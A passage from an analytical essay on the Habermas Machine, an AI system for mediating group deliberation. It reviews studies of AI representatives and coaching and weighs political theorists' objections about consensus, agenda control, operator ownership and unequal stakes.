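The drawback is that each level works from summaries, so anything a table statement leaves out is lost to the levels above. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 residents share an objection and are spread evenly, four to a table. If every table statement reflected only its majority, the objection would disappear at the first step, and the statements passed to the clusters would all agree. Uneven seating could instead let a minority prevail. If a bare majority decided at every level, a view held by six people at each of six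 tables in each of six clusters would win with only 216 supporters. Random seating makes that very unlikely, and the Habermas Machine is meant to do more than follow majorities. But the British experiments measured minority influence only within individual small groups, and Tessler and his colleagues say that hierarchical aggregation still needs testing.

### Sending an AI representative

Hierarchical aggregation still requires 1,000 people to write opinions and critiques. Tessler had already worked on a system that could do some of this for them. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write the critique that a particular person would have written, given that person's opinion and the draft statement. The team first presented this research at a workshop in 2023. They considered a representative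 successful if replacing the person's critique with the model's left the revised statement equally good for the people concerned, even if the wording was quite different.

By this standard, the trained models did well. The revised statements earned about the same predicted agreement whether the models replaced one participant's critique or everyone's, while untrained models made the statements clearly worse. However, the predictions came from a reward model, not the participants. The researchers also observed that the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques, which makes replacing a single critique a weak test. This tendency seems to conflict with the British finding that critiques raised the influence of minorities, although an unusual critique need not come from someone with a minority opinion.

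In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model kept this warning, but the smaller one only praised the draft. Jarrett and colleagues say they built the representatives for simulations, in which designers could try out a procedure cheaply, and do not advocate using them to replace people in real decisions.

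Habermolt puts AI representatives into live deliberations, although the outcomes are not binding. Each agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the answers and periodically joins discussions on its own. It writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements and can add another. The Schulze method then determines the winner. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues found that opinions the agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic (average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer written memories did not write more distinctive opinions.

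Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who took part in one may already have had more distinctive views. Still, the most likely explanation is that the agents fill gaps in their information with views generated by the language model. Such a system could record thousands of participants even though much of the opinion attributed to them comes from the model.

### Whether newer models still need special training

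The essay's emphasis on a well-trained reward model rests on the original study's comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model that had no special training. Current models are far more capable, and researchers now often build versions of the Habermas Machine from prompts alone.

Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement from the opinions in ten Habermolt deliberations, using Gemini 3 Flash for all the new writing. Two other language models judged which statement represented each agent better. In the method closest to the Habermas Machine, the model wrote 15 varied drafts and the agents ranked them. This method beat a single-prompt statement in 24% of clear verdicts from one judge and 36% from the other. Habermolt's own method, in which agents write and rank statements over several weeks, won 62% and 93% of clear verdicts, respectively.

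The first of these results conflicts with the 2024 study, where the simulated election contributed most to the machine's success. A modern model may write such a good first draft that choosing among several adds little. But both the voters and the judges here were AI agents, and Zaghouani cites a study with 2,000 expert evaluations in which AI judges consistently overrated text written by models. Neither Low and colleagues nor Blair and Larson asked people to compare a prompted modern model with the original fine-tuned one, so it is still uncertain whether fine-tuning is worth its cost.

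The comparison also supports the essay's worry about blandness. When Low and colleagues prompted the model to be specific, the judges gave its statements 3.9 and 2.9 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them, compared with 2.2 and 1.5 for Habermolt's usual winners. But one judge found that these more specific statements represented the agents much less well.

### Quality: information and coaching

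Tessler, Evans and colleagues think that AI could make up for the lack of expert testimony in the Habermas Machine's procedure by helping each participant before the group meets. It could answer participants' questions using vetted documents or a web search, and coach them by asking questions that help them work out and express what they think. Coaching might also make the process more equal, since the machine can only represent views it interprets correctly.

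Tessler and his co-authors warn that a one-to-one conversation builds rapport, which makes manipulation easier. An assistant can also lead people to a conclusion without stating anything false, by choosing which facts to mention. They also caution against silencing minority views in the name of better information.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a randomised test of coaching. Each of the 1,173 American participants read a neutral briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or live facial recognition by the police. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think; others answered similar questions in writing on their own; and the rest watched an unrelated video. All the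 participants then discussed the policy by live text chat in 391 groups of three.

A language model scored the discussions on an established index of quality, including how well people justify their claims and whether they respect counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected alone. The first difference means about 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start, where it rose to 0.38. Reflecting alone did not improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

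Gemma 4 served as both coach and judge, so it might have favoured a style it had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and against human readings of 108 messages, and found good agreement. The chatbot also made people feel more empathy for opponents than reflecting alone did, but most differences in attitude between the conditions had faded by the end of the discussion.

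The results are mildly reassuring about manipulation. During the seven minutes, 30% of those who talked to the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. But by the end, opinions had moved about as far in all three conditions, and in the same direction. The chatbot seems to have brought forward changes that discussion would have caused anyway. However, it was instructed to stay neutral and supplied no facts, so the experiment provides little evidence about an AI source of information, or about a coach whose operator wants a particular result.

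Its participants also later talked to each other, which users of the Habermas Machine never do. Better preparation might help people write clearer opinions and so lead to better group statements, but the experiment did not test this.

### Where the machine might be used

Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest starting with informal settings. AI mediation could help people on large online platforms argue more constructively, or agree on notes that correct misleading posts. Organisers could use it to find out what the public wants a citizens' assembly to discuss. It could also make deliberative polls cheaper to run, and it would draft new policy positions, which the polls' moderators do not do now because they mostly manage speaking time. They think some of the most practical uses may be in universities, school boards and neighbourhood associations, which often have to reconcile different views.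 More speculatively, they suggest that parties could use it to negotiate the wording of a platform or a law, and that states could use it to negotiate the wording of an international agreement, perhaps only in the first phase of the talks.

They say that in every use, the machine's statements should be proposals that people can criticise, revise, approve or reject, and that the system should not make binding policy on its own. Blair and Larson ask for the same restriction on their method until researchers understand it better. The essay does not settle who should train and run such a system, or how to protect the sensitive opinions people would entrust to it.

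## Objections from political theorists, and the replies

Treating the machine's statements as only proposals would not satisfy most of the theorists who have criticised it, because they object to the procedure that produces the statements. Habermas, who died in March 2026, was one of the critics. In April 2025 the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that he had not approved the use of his name, saw it as promotion and thought the researchers had misunderstood his theory. Google DeepMind responded that it had "no intention of using the name Habermas" for any future project or service, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post about the article. Alex Ross later wrote in *The New Yorker* that Habermas was "horrified" (quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says, 2026). The January 2026 preprint of Tessler and Evans's essay still uses the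 name, though for a system that already existed.

### Whether agreement is the goal

The researchers chose the name "Habermas Machine" on the grounds that ideal deliberation produces agreement. Nicolás Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that this gets the role of agreement wrong. On Habermas's account, people who argue honestly must be open to reaching agreement, because someone who only wants to impose a position is acting strategically. But they can argue well and never agree, and in a 2022 article Habermas called consensus "unattainable". Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, also argue that Habermas treated agreement as a precondition of the right kind of discussion, not as its goal.

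The Habermas Machine has to end with a statement. Palomo Hernández objects that a group therefore cannot conclude that its members' positions are irreconcilable, and that the machine is considered to have failed if it produces no agreement. The design also seems to present the final statement as the finished product of collective intelligence, but Habermas requires every outcome to stay open to challenge because any decision may turn out to be wrong.

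Tessler, Evans and colleagues had already described a looser goal in an April 2025 essay, six months before Palomo Hernández's article appeared. They take the term "common ground" from linguistics and apply it broadly. A group statement might list shared values, but it could also record that the group agrees on X and disagrees on Y, which would give a later meeting its agenda. They cite Chantal Mouffe, a theorist who regards conflict as a permanent part of politics, in support of statements that mark out legitimate differences. Members might also reach what theorists call meta-consensus, in which they accept an outcome because the process was fair while still disagreeing with its content. In every case, Tessler and colleagues treat the statement as preparation for a negotiation or a vote.

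This answers the complaint about finality fairly well, since nothing in the design stops a group from reopening a question. The complaint about agreement is harder to answer, because the essay describes what such a system could write, while the actual machine chooses among its drafts by predicted agreement alone. For a divided group, the most accurate statement might be "We disagree about votes at 16, because some of us doubt that teenagers would choose independently of their parents", but it will be chosen only if members rank it above a vaguer text that nobody minds.

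A ranking also always produces a winner. Participants could give every statement a low rating, but they could not end a round by rejecting them all. Designers could fix much of this by adding that option and by asking participants whether a text describes their disagreement correctly, as well as whether they agree with it. Until somebody tests such a version, Palomo Hernández's objection holds for the machine the researchers tested, though perhaps not for every hypothetical machine in the essay.

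Alessandro Volpe, a moral philosopher in Milan, is more sympathetic. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), he accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but thinks that using AI to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity and its implicit rationality. Habermas's own distinction between consensus and compromise shows why the nature of the agreement matters. In a consensus, the same reasons convince everyone, while in a compromise each side accepts the result for its own reasons.

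Suppose a group endorses a trial of votes at 16 in local elections. One member hopes the trial will lead to a lower voting age everywhere, and another expects it to fail and settle the matter. Their ballots would be identical, and the machine would record a success. The result would be a success for many practical purposes, and it clearly fits the essay's definition of common ground. But it would not be a consensus in Habermas's sense, which is a good reason to regret naming the machine after him.

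Palomo Hernández also objects that the designers treat fairness as a matter of satisfying preferences. Part of this criticism is out of date because it concerns the utilitarian formula of the 2022 system, which the team had replaced with rankings by 2024. The rest applies to any voting rule. Following the philosopher John Tasioulas, Palomo Hernández argues that deliberation should let people work out what they ought to want, but a machine that predicts preferences takes them as given.

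Some participants in the British experiments changed their minds. Palomo Hernández attributes this to an algorithm's prediction of what they would find acceptable, rather than to any exchange of arguments. This claim goes too far, because the statements could include other members' reasons, and one person's critique could change the text that everyone else read next. Participants could therefore receive each other's arguments, but only in the machine's paraphrase, and they could not ask the person who made an argument to defend it.

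### Deliberation without conversation

According to Palomo Hernández, participants write twice and judge twice in a round, always alone. Palomo Hernández compares this to the division of labour, which makes a job cheaper by splitting it into small tasks but leaves each worker doing less of it. On this view, people produce and rate opinions for the machine and no longer need to be able to argue with one another.

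Henrik Skaug Sætra had made a similar criticism soon after the study came out, in *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay for the *Communications of the ACM* blog. Sætra asks readers to imagine citizens in separate pods who make policy by interacting only with the machine, and argues that this is not deliberation. In Sætra's view, friction between people helps them discover the values behind one another's positions, so a procedure that removes it may produce agreed wording without resolving the real tension. Sætra also points out that the study measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust, respect or understand each other better.

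At Northeastern University in February 2025, José Luis Martí, of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, asked Tessler whether the machine helps people reach agreement through reasoned argument or only collects and refines the common ground they already have. According to the Burnes Center for Social Change, Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" and accepted that digital mediation loses emotional cues and personal bonds. As a remedy, Tessler suggested a hybrid that would combine AI with important parts of ordinary discussion.

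In the essay presented that April, the researchers cite Sætra and make the same concession at more length, so on this point they were responding to criticism they had already heard. They defend caucus mediation by arguing that people may speak more frankly when the others in the group can't judge them. The drawback is that participants build little trust or empathy. Tessler, Evans and colleagues argue that how much this matters depends on the purpose. Reconciling hostile groups may require trust, while a committee settling the text of a document may need less. Even then, they admit, a policy that everybody supports in principle may fail in practice if people don't trust each other. They also point out that decisions often affect many more people than can attend a meeting, and that a digital process could include more of them.

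Participants usually felt that they had influenced the outcome, and in surveys they frequently said that they had learned about the issue and about other viewpoints, and that they liked the process. These responses are some evidence against the view that the process reduces people to supplying input for a machine. They don't answer Sætra's objection, because someone can feel heard by the mediator and still think no better of the people on the other side.

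The essay also cites a 2023 study of Stanford's platform for online deliberative polls, in which participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. Those participants talked to each other by video while the software managed the conversation, so the study supports Tessler's hybrid more than it supports the procedure used in the British experiments.

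In one possible hybrid, which appears in the essay, a human facilitator would ask the machine for drafts, edit them and bring them to the group. In another, members would discuss the first winning statement face to face before writing their critiques. The hybrid is a reasonable answer to Martí, but conversation brings back problems that the machine was supposed to remove, and Fishkin's trilemma returns with them. A thousand people can write opinions in the same five minutes, but to talk they would have to split into small groups, where confident speakers could dominate again.

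### Outsourcing the effort

Citizens may also need practice at deliberating, regardless of the text it produces. Letting a machine deliberate for them can be compared to sending a robot to the gym, which does not make its owner any fitter. The comparison fits a digital twin, a model that simulates a particular citizen and deliberates in that person's place, but not the *Science* study, whose participants wrote their own opinions and critiques and ranked the statements themselves.

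Low and colleagues count this effort as a limitation. They write that an AI mediator speeds up the mediation, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Their website, Habermolt, hands much of that work to AI agents, so the gym comparison applies to it directly. The comparison would also apply to the digital representatives Tessler helped develop, if anyone used them outside simulations.

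A milder version of the worry applies to the Habermas Machine. Palomo Hernández, citing the philosopher Mathias Risse, warns that people who delegate collective decisions to AI may lose the abilities those decisions require. Members of a group that has to write its own compromise must work out what the others could live with and put it into words. The Habermas Machine does this for them. But a human mediator who drafts proposals does it too, so the risk comes from handing the drafting to any third party. The British experiments did not test whether participants became better or worse at finding compromises on their own.

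### Who sets the questions and who owns the mediator

Palomo Hernández objects that a language model, and the researchers who filtered its questions, set the agenda for the British experiments. This conflicts with the political scientist Robert Dahl's criterion that the members of a democratic association must control its agenda. The researchers' examples for the model included whether horoscopes are good for people to read and whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations. "Further" can suggest that these taxes have already gone up a lot, and Palomo Hernández also complains that the examples included horoscopes but not the regulation of large technology companies. A model that extrapolates from past controversies may also overlook settled matters that a community wants to reopen.

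Palomo Hernández concedes that generating questions is not strictly part of the machine and that participants could choose their own. The objection is a fairly weak criticism of the experiments, because the researchers needed thousands of questions to train the system and had good reason to protect paid volunteers from abuse. It would become serious if one company supplied both the questions and the mediator for a real public decision.

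Palomo Hernández argues that research like this works as marketing for Google. If people see AI helping to heal political divisions, they may worry less about it and demand less regulation, which would benefit the company. Oleart and Palomo Hernández suspect that technology companies use such projects to make a profit-seeking business look public-spirited. This is conjecture about motives, and it could be true even if the machine worked exactly as the experiments suggest. A more troubling argument is about ownership and doesn't depend on motives. Whoever runs the mediator chooses the model that writes the drafts, the data used to train the reward model and the rule for counting the ballots, and could change any of them without the participants noticing.

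Tessler has told the press that the team trained the model to mediate, not to persuade. This is a fair description of the training, because the team rewarded statements that group members rated highly and did not reward any particular opinion. It is less convincing as a guarantee that the model won't persuade people. Participants ranked the statements after reading them, so a statement that changed someone's mind would have earned the same high rank as one the person already agreed with. Training on such rankings could therefore favour persuasive statements without anyone intending it. The researchers' checks found no clear evidence that biased statements had moved opinions, but the checks were limited, and another operator could train a similar system to persuade.

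Sætra worries that people who regard the machine as neutral will examine its statements less carefully. Tessler, Evans and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's output even when it is better than a human's. They propose to build trust by explaining how the system works and publishing comparisons with human mediators. Both problems could arise in the same group, and efforts to win over the sceptics might make everyone else less careful. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also propose showing people the machine's predictions about them, which looks like the better remedy because it gives both sceptics and enthusiasts something to check.

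The essay leaves open who should train and run such systems. The question concerns its authors' employer, since all eleven list Google DeepMind as an affiliation. The researchers have published their questions and data, which outsiders have already used to test alternatives. But this material does not let outsiders inspect the mediator in operation, and Palomo Hernández notes that the company has not made the machine available to the public.

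In *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, an online letter to *Science*, Spang and Coeckelbergh raise a fairness problem that any operator would face, even an independent one. The simulated election gives every ballot the same weight. If a town used the machine to discuss demolishing a block of flats, a tenant who would lose their home would have no more say than someone living miles away. The rankings would also not show how much more the tenant cared.

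Adjusting the voting rule to amplify minorities, as the essay suggests, would not reliably help the tenants, because they might disagree among themselves or even be a majority. Giving extra votes to people with more at stake would help, but somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and people might exaggerate their stake.

### What agreement among citizens can change

In *Public opinion alone won't save democracy*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science* as the study, political scientists Nyhan and Titiunik (2024) argue that protecting democracy also depends on elites, rules and institutions. Their argument limits what the study could achieve but doesn't dispute its findings. Even if the machine worked perfectly and most of a country endorsed its statement on electoral reform, a government that benefits from the existing rules could ignore it. Nor would a clearer statement of public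 opinion restrain a leader who refuses to accept an election defeat, since that leader already knows what the voters want.

The essay is open to this criticism because it says that governments and other bodies struggle to enact policies that reflect people's values simply because they lack information about the range of views. That is sometimes true. But in the essay's own example, consultation on donor kidneys led to a better allocation system only because an organisation had the authority and the will to adopt the new formula. Where officials know what the public wants and have reasons to do something else, a clearer statement of public opinion will change little. The essay does acknowledge that well-resourced interests can distort how public opinion appears, and it asks whether trust in the machine could survive real political conflict.

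Oleart and Palomo Hernández are more radical. They would rather strengthen parties, trade unions and social movements than improve the mediator. They argue that opinions gain political force through these groups, which can organise people and put pressure on a government. They call the Habermas Machine's result "deliberation without citizens" because it deals with individuals one at a time and bypasses such groups.

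The two aims can sometimes be pursued together. A party could use the machine to draft its platform, as the essay suggests, and a union could use it to find out what its members would accept in a pay dispute. The statement would then come from a body with some power to act on it. But the body would have to exist already, and its leaders would have to be willing to let the members' statement constrain them.
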